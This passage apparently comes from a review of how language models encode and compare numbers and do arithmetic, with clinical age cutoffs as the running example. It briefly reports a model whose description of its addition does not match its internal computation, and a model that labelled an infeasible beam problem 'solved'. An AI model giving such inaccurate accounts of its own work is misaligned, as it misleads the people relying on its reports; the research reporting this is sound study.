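|---|---|---|---|
| 74 to 75 | 0.013 | 1 (units) | 1 |
| 79 to 80 | 0.013 | 1 (units) + 1 (tens) | 2 |
| 74 to 84 | 0.127 | 1 (tens) | 1 |
| 74 to 24 | 1.126 | 5 (tens) | 1 |

If the hidden states place numbers on a logarithmic line, the change from 79 to 80 is about as large as the change at any other birthday in old age. On the other two accounts, it is larger than the changes at the birthdays just before it, because both digits change. An imprecise position on the line would turn 74 into 72 or 77, which would slightly distort many risk estimates, whereas a misread digit could turn 74 into 24, which would badly distort a few.

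The codes can coexist, because a hidden state with 4,096 entries has room for several, and each method is suited to finding one of them. Cacioli's distances mostly reflect rough size because every number above 9 in his set ended in 0 or 5, which makes a code for the units digit hard to detect. He planned to check for repeating patterns if the simpler models fitted badly, but they fitted well, so he never ran the check. He did find digit effects, but the number of digits explained 8% to 15% of the distances, while log-magnitude explained 55% to 63%. Levy and Geva allow that other codes may exist alongside the digits.

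Work on arithmetic supports this. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, summarises earlier findings that models represent numbers with waves of different lengths, where long waves encode approximate size and short waves encode exact remainders. It also cites Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that models represent numbers on a helix, a shape that circles around while moving along a line. A helix can represent both the order of numbers and their repeating digits. The edit-distance effect may partly result from how models represent digits, since numerals that share digits also share positions on the circles.

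However, repeating patterns alone are weak evidence for a usable digit code. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every system they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in text. People write round numbers more often, which is enough to produce the pattern. They trained models of about 300 million parameters on identical text and probed the embeddings for the last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored at chance although its pattern was stronger. In models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, the last digit could be read almost perfectly. The digit code therefore appears to be a real and widespread feature of transformers.

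### Ages inside five models

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, gave five open-weight models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, MedGemma 27B, Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS 120B) prompts about people aged 1 to 100, with versions for "he", "she" and "someone". They plotted the hidden states from each layer using UMAP, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map.

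In Llama 3.3 70B, the ages formed a path that curved at many layers, sometimes reversed direction, and differed between men and women. At layer 37, the path broke between 17 and 18 in all three versions of the prompt. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the model separates teenagers from adults. This is plausible, since text about people changes at that age, with "girl" becoming "woman" and different legal rules applying. They found no other break at that layer, including at 65 and 75, where medical scores often change.

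The maps are weak evidence about distance, because UMAP tries to keep near neighbours together but can stretch, bend or tear the rest. A path that is straight in the full hidden state can look curved on the map, and a modest step between 17 and 18 can look like a wide gap. The measure of linearity has the same weakness, because it fits a straight line to the two map coordinates and not to the full hidden states. Most models had a nearly straight path at some layer. At the final layer, the fit explained only about 60% of the variation in age for Gemma 3 and Qwen. That could mean that age had become harder to read from the hidden states, or only that UMAP had bent the path.

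The break may also have little effect on answers, because it appeared at layer 37, and Marinescu and colleagues concluded that Llama handles age mainly in layers 0 to 5. They based this on the maps and three other methods, such as removing a layer and grading the damage to the response. A probe trained on the full hidden states from many differently worded sentences would be a better test of the curve and the break.

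### From reading a number to using it

Researchers can test directly whether a model uses a number in its hidden states by changing the number there and seeing whether the answer changes, as Levy and Geva did with digits.

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied how hidden states represent numeric facts such as years of birth. They asked Llama 2 13B for the birth years of 1,000 well-known people and looked for a few directions in the hidden states that predicted its answers. Seven directions explained 91% of the variation. They then pushed the hidden states along one direction at a time for people whose data had not been used to find the directions. Without a push, the model correctly gave the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. As they pushed harder along the leading direction, the answer moved to 1929, 1932 and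 1941.

Pushing the hidden state in the opposite direction gave earlier years, but unevenly. The answer went from 1887 to 1882 and then, at a moderate push, to 1619. The relationship was mostly monotone, and the direction clearly affected the output. An age in a note differs from a birth year recalled from training because the numeral "74" remains in the text, and later layers can still attend to it even if someone alters one hidden state.

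A probe can also find the wrong direction. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) repeated the birth-year test on Llama 2 7B with 8,000 names. They trained one probe without a penalty on large weights and others with penalties of different sizes. To test a probe, they replaced the value of one person's hidden state along the probe's direction with the value from a person born in another decade, then checked whether the predicted decade changed to match.

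The probe without a penalty had the smallest error on the names it was trained on, 0.067 against 0.251 for the best penalised probe. But swapping values along its direction left the error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap. The penalised probe reduced that error to 7.1, and a direction trained specifically to change the answer reduced it to 6.4.

Their explanation follows from the formula for the weight that a probe gives to each independent direction in the hidden states:

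weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the direction + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples. In an invented example with two directions, one varies a lot (variance 5) and has a covariance of 0.5 with the birth year. The other barely varies (variance 0.0001) and has a covariance of 0.001 by chance. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.1 and 10, so the nearly constant direction gets by far the larger weight. With λ/n = 1.25, the value for their best probe, the weights become 0.08 and 0.0008. The penalty removes most of the noise and reduces the useful direction's weight by only a fifth.

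Testing on unseen names exposed the faulty probe in Llama, where its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. In a small transformer from the same study, testing on unseen cases did not expose the fault. The probe without a penalty predicted those cases about ten times better than the penalised one but still had no effect on the output. Testing on unseen cases, the standard test for a probe, can therefore miss this fault.

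Yuchi and colleagues used a penalty, which makes this fault less likely, but they set λ to 1 and did not choose it by its effect on the model's answers. They say that they never changed the hidden states while a model was answering. Their fine-tuning result supports a link between being able to read a number's size from the hidden states and the model answering correctly, but the fine-tuning changed both at once.

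Cacioli tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the size information in its hidden states by shifting them along the direction for log-magnitude and measuring the effect on comparisons such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight". At layer 5, the shift changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of a shift in a random direction. At layer 23, where the distances between hidden states followed the logarithm most closely and size was easiest to read, the effect was barely larger than for a random direction. He notes that later layers may use size in ways that a single straight direction would not reveal.

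*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution. In a simulation, a linear probe recovered the underlying variables almost perfectly from an untrained random network with about 100 hidden units. The paper studied simulations and image models, so its results don't measure the problem in language models. But a language model's hidden states can have several thousand entries, which give a probe even more dimensions to use, and the untrained network of Wallace and colleagues is a small example of the same effect with numerals.

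Information that can be read from a model's hidden states also does not always help the model do its task. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that extra training made the last digit of a sum easy to read from a model's hidden states, but the model's accuracy still collapsed when the numbers had more digits than those in its training.

For clinical risk, the closest evidence comes from Zhan and colleagues, who tested a zero-shot score for death within 90 days and also trained a linear probe on Qwen3 8B's final hidden state for the same prompt, using 8,126 labelled records. The probe's average AUROC was 0.868, against 0.858 for the zero-shot score, and its advantage in the paired comparison across cancers was 0.011. The direct answer therefore contained nearly all the ranking information that a linear probe could find, which was not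 true of the answers about mixed notation in Yuchi's small models. However, these results are for the whole note, and age is only one part of it. If the final hidden state understated the effect of age, the probe and the direct answer would both have that error, and the gap between them could still be small.

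## Comparing two quantities

A rule such as "over 65" requires a comparison. Models now compare plain whole numbers almost without error, and the remaining errors mostly involve decimals in small models and quantities with different units.

### Plain numbers in the same notation

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, gave six open-weight models 1,000 random questions of the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". They counted an answer as correct if the model scored the right word, "Yes" or "No", above the wrong one. Llama 3 8B reached 98.1%, and the other five, including a Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters, reached 99.7% or 99.8%. They studied only models that scored at least 98%, so other small models may do worse. These results agree with those of Yuchi and colleagues, whose small models had perfect scores when both numbers were in the same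 notation.

Larger models compare numbers accurately until the numerals get too long. Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on increasingly long numerals and recorded the length up to which each model stayed at least 90% accurate. GPT-5.4 was strong on whole numbers, and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed accurate on much longer decimals than the other two. Ages have only two or three digits, far fewer than the numerals at these limits.

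### The "9.11 or 9.9" error

In July 2024, GPT-4o, Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, according to TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024). Tencent's chatbot got it right by subtracting 9.9 from 9.11 and getting a negative result. ChatGPT and Kimi gave the right answer when users added that they meant the numerical value.

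That correction fits one proposed cause, that the models treated the numerals as something other than decimals. 9.11 comes after 9.9 if they are software versions, or if they are dates, whether the day or the month is written first. Ages written in years and months can work the same way, with a child aged 7.10 being older than one aged 7.9.

Ni attributes the error to the tokenizer. If it splits the numerals into 9 · . · 11 and 9 · . · 9, the model may compare the last tokens and pick 9.11 as the larger number. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5 reads every digit as a separate token and still makes the error. Writing out the steps did not prevent it in an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), where Qwen2.5 7B compared 9.11 with 9.8 and concluded that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. In an example from *Concise Reasoning in the Lens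 of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 compared 8.11 and 8.9 correctly because it first rewrote 0.9 as 0.90.

A third suspect is a preference for the numeral with more digits. *Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, a blog post based on about 15 hours of experiments, tested Gemma 2 2B on 500 questions of each type and allowed only "Yes" or "No" as answers. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

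| Numbers in "Is a > b?" | Correct answer is Yes | Correct answer is No |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals of different lengths | 100 | 15 |
| Decimals of equal length | 100 | 5 |
| Whole numbers of different lengths | 99 | 71 |
| Whole numbers of equal length | 99 | 74 |

Decimals of equal length were slightly harder to compare than decimals of different lengths, so digit count was not the main cause of the errors. The model answered "Yes" to nearly every question about decimals. Its hidden states shortly before the last layer gave the right answer 80% to 90% of the time, but the last layer pushed the output towards "Yes". Switching off about 50 of that layer's 9,216 neurons removed much of the bias. Length did seem to matter for whole numbers, since the model separated "Yes" from "No" along a somewhat different direction when the two numbers had different lengths.

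*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) describes a similar repair in Llama 3.1 8B. The model got a comparison wrong only in some prompt formats, and an intervention on eight attention heads (each head computes one attention sum) in one layer corrected the error in all 3,000 trials. The paper concludes that even-numbered heads handle numerical comparison. That would be strange as a general rule, because heads are numbered arbitrarily.

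Leading models of 2026 no longer make the original error. The AI company Opper asked Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 the original question, and all four answered correctly. All four models in Opper's *is 9.9 bigger than 9.12?* also answered correctly. Each test was a single question, and the 9.11 example is so well known that models have probably seen it in training.

The ambiguity has also produced the opposite error, in which models treat version numbers as decimals. When the testing site 16x Eval asked which *version* is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and explained its choice by comparing the numbers as decimals. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 9.11, but its explanation also confused versions with decimals. Both models are from 2025.

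### Quantities with different units

Clinical notes often require a harder comparison, between quantities in different units. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Five were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions: Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. The other two were the instruction-trained versions of Qwen3 4B and 8B.

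The questions came from five unit settings: metric length, imperial length, metric mass, and mixtures of metric and imperial units for length and for mass. The numbers ranged from 0.001 to just under 10,000. To measure how close two quantities are, Sasaki and colleagues defined the Quantity Margin:

QM = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s(u₁) − log s(u₂)

r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, and s(u₁) and s(u₂) are the sizes of their units relative to a common base unit. The logarithms are to base 10. The margin is positive when the first quantity is larger and negative when the second is larger.

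For 110 cm against 1.2 m, with the metre as the base unit, s is 0.01 for centimetres and 1 for metres:

QM = 2.041 − 0.079 + (−2) − 0 = −0.04

So 1.2 m is larger, by a small margin. Drug doses raise the same problem. For 0.5 mg against 450 micrograms, with the milligram as the base unit, s is 1 for milligrams and 0.001 for micrograms:

QM = −0.301 − 2.653 + 0 − (−3) = 0.05

A 0.5 mg dose is larger than a 450 microgram dose, although 450 is 900 times 0.5. Sasaki and colleagues did not test micrograms, but their metric mass setting included milligrams and grams, which also differ by a factor of 1,000.

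Accuracy depended strongly on the margin in all seven models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from a test of two answer formats. In one, the model wrote out the larger quantity, and in the other it chose between A and B:

| Size of the margin | Larger ÷ smaller | Written out, first larger | Written out, second larger | A or B, first larger | A or B, second larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
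| 0 to 0.2 | 1 to 1.6 | 75 | 79 | 79 | 82 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 87 | 88 | 93 | 91 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 3.2 to 10 | 92 | 93 | 99 | 97 |
| 1 to 2 | 10 to 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Comparisons that mixed metric and imperial units tended to be harder than those within one system, and models tended to do better with "centimeter" than with "cm". The order of the quantities had little effect. When Sasaki and colleagues swapped them, Qwen3 4B picked the same quantity in 93.9% of cases.

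### Separate cues or a common scale

To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a person would probably convert 1.2 m to 120 cm and compare 110 with 120. A model could instead add up rough cues, such as which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. These cues conflict here, because 110 is the larger numeral but the metre is the larger unit. They always conflict when two quantities in different units are nearly equal, because the quantity with the larger unit must have the smaller numeral.

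To decide between these accounts, Sasaki and colleagues fitted surrogate models, which are simple formulas that predict a language model's preference from features of the question. They measured the preference as the average log-probability per token of writing the first quantity, minus the same figure for the second. They fitted each surrogate to 20,000 comparisons and tested it on 5,000 others. The table gives the percentage of variation in preference that each one explained, for Qwen3 4B (the base model) and metric lengths:

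| What the surrogate uses | All comparisons | Margin within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The Quantity Margin | 69.0 | 2.2 |
| The size of each quantity on a common scale | 69.2 | 3.5 |
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7 | 76.3 |
| Numeral difference and unit difference in coarse steps | 83.6 | 74.9 |

In the close cases, two yes-or-no facts explain three quarters of the variation in the model's preferences, while the true answer explains almost none. An advantage remained when small neural networks replaced the formulas as surrogates. In close cases, the numeral and unit differences then explained 73.6% of the variation, compared with 35.9% for the sizes on a common scale, so the simplicity of the formulas was not the only cause.

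The cue account fits less well in one setting, where lengths mix metric and imperial units. There, the two yes-or-no facts predicted preferences worse than the margin did (70.3% against 77.7%), and even the coarse steps explained only 30.3% of the variation in close cases.

The researchers then changed the hidden states to test whether the cues influence the answer. Their method learns which part of a hidden state carries each cue and replaces that part with the matching part from another question. For example, one question might have the numerals 800 and 2, a log difference of 2.6, and another might compare centimetres with metres, a log difference of −2. If the model uses these cues, copying both into a third question should make it choose the first quantity, because their sum, 0.6, is above zero.

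On matched sets of questions, Sasaki and colleagues found that the model's answer followed the prediction in 89.1% of cases when they swapped the numeral and unit differences, and in 80.8% when they swapped the two common-scale sizes. Swapping randomly chosen parts gave about 50%, which is chance. The result favours separate cues, but 80.8% is far above chance, so the model probably also contains some information about converted sizes. Sasaki and colleagues accept that exact conversion and rough cues may coexist in the same model.

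The results above are for direct answers. In sample outputs, a reasoning version of Qwen3 4B converted 4.597 cm to 45.97 mm and correctly chose 46.431 mm, although the margin was only −0.004. The study did not measure the accuracy of reasoning models, and its largest model had 32 billion parameters. Errors near equality also occur in a larger model, GPT-4.1, which did worst on close pairs in the mixed-notation test of Yuchi and colleagues.

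### Distance effects and comparison circuits

People show a similar pattern. They compare 9 with 2 faster than 9 with 8, which psychologists call the distance effect. When the distance is the same, they compare small numbers faster than large ones, which is the size effect. The ratio effect combines the two, with speed depending on the ratio between the numbers. Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for these effects in the embeddings of digits and number words. They assumed that two numbers with more similar embeddings correspond to a slower human response, and they found human-like patterns across models with different designs.

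A language model can compare two numbers correctly even when their embeddings are similar. In 2024 Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. The model was right for 94% of pairs that differed in the units digit, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. If it had compared approximate sizes, it should have done much worse on the pairs that differed in the units.

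Bhardia and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that make the comparison, often called a circuit. They ran each model on a question whose answer is "Yes" and on the same question with the numbers swapped. Then they copied the internal values of one component at a time from the first run into the second and measured the change in the answer's score *z*:

effect = (z_patched − z_swapped) / (z_original − z_swapped)

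An effect of 0 means the component made no difference, and 1 means it restored the original answer completely. In Qwen2.5 3B, two attention heads in layer 24 had effects of 0.37 and 0.20 on four-digit numbers, and no other head exceeded 0.08. The same two heads had the largest effects on two-digit numbers, the length of most ages. The hidden states clearly separated true from false comparisons only after this layer. Pushing the output of either head along its main direction shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No" and often reversed the answer.

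The other Qwen models had a similar structure in their middle or late layers. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the hidden states separated true from false before the most influential heads, and the computation seemed to be spread over many heads. The second most influential head in Llama 3 8B had an odd number, which is further reason to doubt the even-head rule. Models can therefore reach nearly the same accuracy through different mechanisms, and a repair that works in one may not work in another.

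### What this means for "over 65"

Applying the rule "over 65" to a patient aged 66 means deciding whether 66 > 65. The margin is log 66 − log 65, or 0.007, far smaller than in the two worked examples. On the log scale, every age from 42 to 103 is within 0.2 of this cutoff, the range in which Sasaki's models made the most errors. Those errors probably do not carry over to age comparisons, because both ages are in years, so comparing the numerals alone always gives the right answer.

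When ages are in different units, the lower age can have the larger numeral. A model comparing 18 months with a cutoff of 2 years has to treat 18 months as the lower age even though 18 is greater than 2, and the margin is −0.12. Sasaki and colleagues did not test units of time, but this comparison has the same structure as the ones that caused errors.

Bhardia and colleagues' near-perfect scores are only weak evidence that models can compare 65 with 66 correctly. If the researchers sampled the four-digit numbers evenly, only about one question in 4,500 would compare consecutive numbers, so a model could get all of those wrong and still score above 99.9%. Levy and Geva's pairs that differ only in the units digit are the closest test, since they include 65 against 66 and about one in five are consecutive. The 6% error rate on these pairs is for a small model from 2024, and Levy and Geva did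 not report results for consecutive numbers separately.

None of these tests included pairs of equal numbers. A patient aged exactly 65 is not "over 65" but does meet "65 or over", and people often use the first phrase when they mean the second. An error at 65 may therefore come from the wording of the rule, even if the model compares numbers correctly.

The tests also give both numbers in the question. A fine-tuned classifier reads a note that gives the patient's age but no cutoff, so its accuracy on "Is 66 > 65?" would not show whether its predicted risk jumps at 65.

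## Arithmetic with and without written reasoning

When a record gives a date of birth instead of an age, a model has to calculate the age before comparing it with a cutoff. Models can add short numbers almost without error without writing out the steps, using methods quite unlike school arithmetic. They often get longer calculations wrong, but writing out the steps or using a calculator fixes most of those errors.

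### How a model adds 36 and 59

A model that answers "36 + 59 =" directly must produce "95" in one pass through its layers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) traced that pass in three open-weight models, using all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia 6.9B 77.2%.

They found that all three models use a helix, the combination of a line and circles described earlier. Its circles complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100, so the models can add numbers by adding turns, as on FoNE's dials:

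| One turn every | 36 | 59 | Total | What it implies about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | about 95 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5, the same position as 0.5 | ends in 5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0, the same position as 0 | multiple of 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | odd |

The model only needs an approximate reading of the 100 dial. If the dial puts the answer somewhere between 90 and 100, the last digit determines the exact number. For 74 + 59, the dial completes a full turn and stops 0.33 of the way through the next, so the model needs the line to distinguish 133 from 33.

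In GPT-J the calculation takes four steps:

1. The hidden states at the two numerals hold a helix for 36 and a helix for 59.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both to the last token.
3. Feed-forward blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, combine them in layers 14 to 18 into a helix for the sum.
4. Feed-forward blocks in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into a score for each possible answer.

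To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the model's hidden state at that number with the fitted helix for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for copying in the complete original hidden state and 3.09 for a polynomial curve fitted to the same states. The helix also worked well for subtracting 23, but it did worse than a generic summary of the hidden states for multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5, so it explains addition better than arithmetic in general. GPT-J's number line also breaks sharply at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers, including ages of 100 and over, differently.

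*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* also describes dials, but with different roles for the model's components. It reports that feed-forward blocks mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention does most of the exact calculation, such as computing whether the sum is odd. Different models may have learned different methods.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, based on tracing which internal components influence which others. When the model adds 36 and 59, it uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with a component for "about 36 plus about 60" activating another for "a sum near 92". The other finds the last digit exactly, with components for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activating one for "the sum ends in 5", much like an entry in a memorised addition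 table. Together these give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

When users asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1, but no component in this account carries a 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations and learned to do the addition itself separately. So when a model answers directly, its later description of the calculation is poor evidence of how it reached the number.

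*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examines single neurons and describes the way a language model does arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron responds to a simple pattern and raises the scores of the answers that fit it. One neuron, for example, raises the scores of results from 4 to 6. For 36 + 59, suppose that one neuron adds a point to every number from 90 to 99, another to every number ending in 5 and a third to every odd number. The correct answer, 95, then gets three points, while 85 and 93 get two and 88 gets none. The correct answer scores highest without any neuron calculating the sum, and no single rule has to be reliable.

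These accounts probably describe the same process at different levels. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 detects one position on the 10 dial, and a neuron for the range from 90 to 99 detects part of the 100 dial.

### How a carry goes wrong

In the two-path account, the model misses a carry when its rough estimate is too far off. If its estimate for 36 + 59 were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is the result of leaving out the carried 1.

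Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied such errors in Qwen3 4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They define a carry potential Φ for each column:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the tens column of 36 + 59, Φ is 15/10 = 1.5, so the carry is 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model holds a noisy estimate of Φ and errs when the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number:

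| Sum | Units column | Φ | Correct carry | Answer if the carry is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 53 | 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 99 instead of 89 |
| 36 + 54 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 | 80 instead of 90 |
| 36 + 59 | 15 | 1.5 | 1 | 85 instead of 95 |

It would take much larger noise to spoil the last sum than the other two. Wrong answers in the experiment were mostly off by one in a digit, and their hidden states lay in the zones between neighbouring digits. Even when a model was about to write the wrong digit, small probes could often read the correct one from its hidden state. Wen and colleagues used this to build a check that corrected many errors while the model was answering.

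Two-digit sums tolerate more noise than longer ones. With one column to the right, Φ can be 0.9 or 1.0 but nothing in between, so a model's boundary can fall anywhere in that gap. With two columns, Φ can also take values such as 0.99, so the gap is smaller.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in larger models. They asked the models to add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write just the answer, with 100 problems for each length. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model became less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made some errors by 20 digits.

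Misalignment and close-carry mistakes accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a misalignment, the model added the numbers as if one had shifted sideways by a few digits. In a close-carry mistake, a column added up to exactly 9 or 10 and the model carried when it shouldn't have or failed to carry when it should have.

Errors on close carries occurred at roughly random places, so the probability of getting a sum with *n* close carries right is about (1 − p)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of an error at each one. About one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. If *p* were 1%, such a sum would be right 86% of the time, while a two-digit sum, with at most two close carries, would be right at least 98% of the time. Bie and colleagues did see occasional errors on two- and three-digit sums, but the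 steep drops in accuracy came with numbers longer than any in a patient record.

### Why written steps help

Suppose someone asks for a 74-year-old's age in days, ignoring leap years, which is 74 × 365 = 27,010. In a direct answer the model has to write the leading digits before anything else, and they depend on carries from the columns below. An estimate that is 1% too low would begin with 26. With written steps, the model can split the problem:

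- 70 × 365 = 25,550
- 4 × 365 = 1,460
- 25,550 + 1,460 = 27,010

Each line is simple enough for the model to compute in one pass, and it can read 25,550 back from the text, as in the earlier blood pressure example, instead of keeping an approximate partial result in its hidden states. A reader can also check the written lines for errors.

Some of the benefit of written reasoning comes from the extra computation rather than the content of the steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested this with filler tokens. After ten solved examples, a model had to answer without reasoning, either immediately or after a count from 1 to 100, which is unrelated to the problem. The count raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 from 61.7% to 91.7% on one set of arithmetic problems and from 65.7% to 72.8% on multiplication of four-digit numbers. Gemini 3 Flash was already 96.0%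 accurate on the multiplication problems and gained one point. The Opus figures may be somewhat distorted, because its interface does not let researchers fix how a reply begins. Filler did not help GPT-3.5 in Singh and Strouse's earlier experiments, so newer models may have learned to use the additional tokens.

### The cost of written steps

Kreitner and colleagues measured what written reasoning adds and what it costs. They gave eight models 500 problems for each of nine tasks and told them not to use tools, though they could not verify that the commercial models obeyed. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged from tiny fractions to hundreds of trillions. The table shows GPT-5 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings:

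| Task | Exactly right, lowest | Exactly right, highest | Tokens, lowest | Tokens, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 98.4% | 21 | 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 97.8% | 21 | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 91.4% | 22 | 16,165 |
| Mean of two to five numbers | 33.2% | 73.8% | 20 | 3,613 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 34.4% | 21 | 19,709 |

The reasoning that Kreitner and colleagues describe took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation, although the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B averaged only 1,820 per multiplication and got 87.2% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 12,000 tokens per multiplication but got only 42.2% right, up from 20.6% with minimal reasoning.

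They also report that models with little or no reasoning stayed below 60% on multiplication, division, exponentiation and standard deviation. That figure is not the share of correct answers. It is a score for how many leading digits are right:

score = −log₁₀(|ŷ − y| / (|ŷ| + |y|)) / 15

Here y is the true result, ŷ is the model's answer, and the score cannot exceed 1. If a model gives 27,310 for 74 × 365, the error term is 300/54,320, or 0.0055, and the score is 0.15. A score of 50% means that about seven of the 15 digits were right, which would be more than enough for any dose or risk estimate. The exact-match figures are far lower because one wrong digit in 15 counts as a failure. Clinical calculations are usually much shorter. For example, the arithmetic questions about vital signs by Nguyen and colleagues take one to three steps with readings such as 118 and 70.

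### Results from 2026

Ni tested newer models on two benchmarks with different aims. Number Cookbook isolates 17 elementary tasks, such as adding, comparing or counting digits, with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. It separates numbers of ordinary length from longer ones. NumericBench places numbers in passages and lists, so the model also has to find the right ones. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

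| Model | Number Cookbook, ordinary length | Number Cookbook, longer numbers | NumericBench, plain arithmetic | NumericBench, arithmetic in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6 | 40.2 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 | 71.0 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5 | 63.4 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 77.0 |

More reasoning helped Gemini 3 mainly on longer numbers, where it gained 28.7 percentage points on tasks that follow a procedure, such as addition, and 9.3 points on tasks such as comparing numbers or converting formats. On numbers of ordinary length, more reasoning lowered its score by about six points overall. Requests averaged 6,247 tokens at the high reasoning setting and 293 at the minimal one.

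The models' rankings also change between the benchmarks. GPT-5.4 was the weakest on Number Cookbook and the strongest on arithmetic in NumericBench, so a score on isolated sums is a poor predictor of performance on sums inside a text. Some of Ni's results seem to be effects of scoring or answer format. On a set of school word problems, Claude Opus 4.6 got 75.7% of the basic version right and 85.5% of a version with an extra condition, even though the extra condition should make the problems harder.

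The newest models do well on realistic multi-step calculations. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (October 2026), Yang and Wang asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, to calculate the load at which a steel beam collapses and the speed at which a turbine disk bursts. Each model's median error was 0.014% or less.

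Some models then failed to act on the number. Claude Opus 5 solved all 38 feasible designs but accepted 19 of 20 beams loaded beyond their collapse point. In one reply it stated that the load exceeded the limit and still labelled the problem "solved". When Yang and Wang asked only whether a new set of designs was feasible, the same model rejected every infeasible one. Similarly, a model applying medical rules could work out a patient's age correctly and still fill in a form as if the patient were in another age group.

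Letting a model use a calculator or run code removes most arithmetic errors. When Bie and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, it usually added the numbers with a short program. This was the only setup whose accuracy did not drop significantly on long numbers. The remaining errors occurred when the model did not use the tool or copied its result incorrectly.

### Wrong sums and new proofs

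Language models that make mistakes in long additions also do research mathematics. Bie and colleagues point out that systems from Google and OpenAI have won medals in international competitions and proved new lemmas. The paper also cites a problem from a 2022 learning theory conference that GPT-5.2 solved. This combination of abilities looks paradoxical because people learn arithmetic long before they learn to write proofs.

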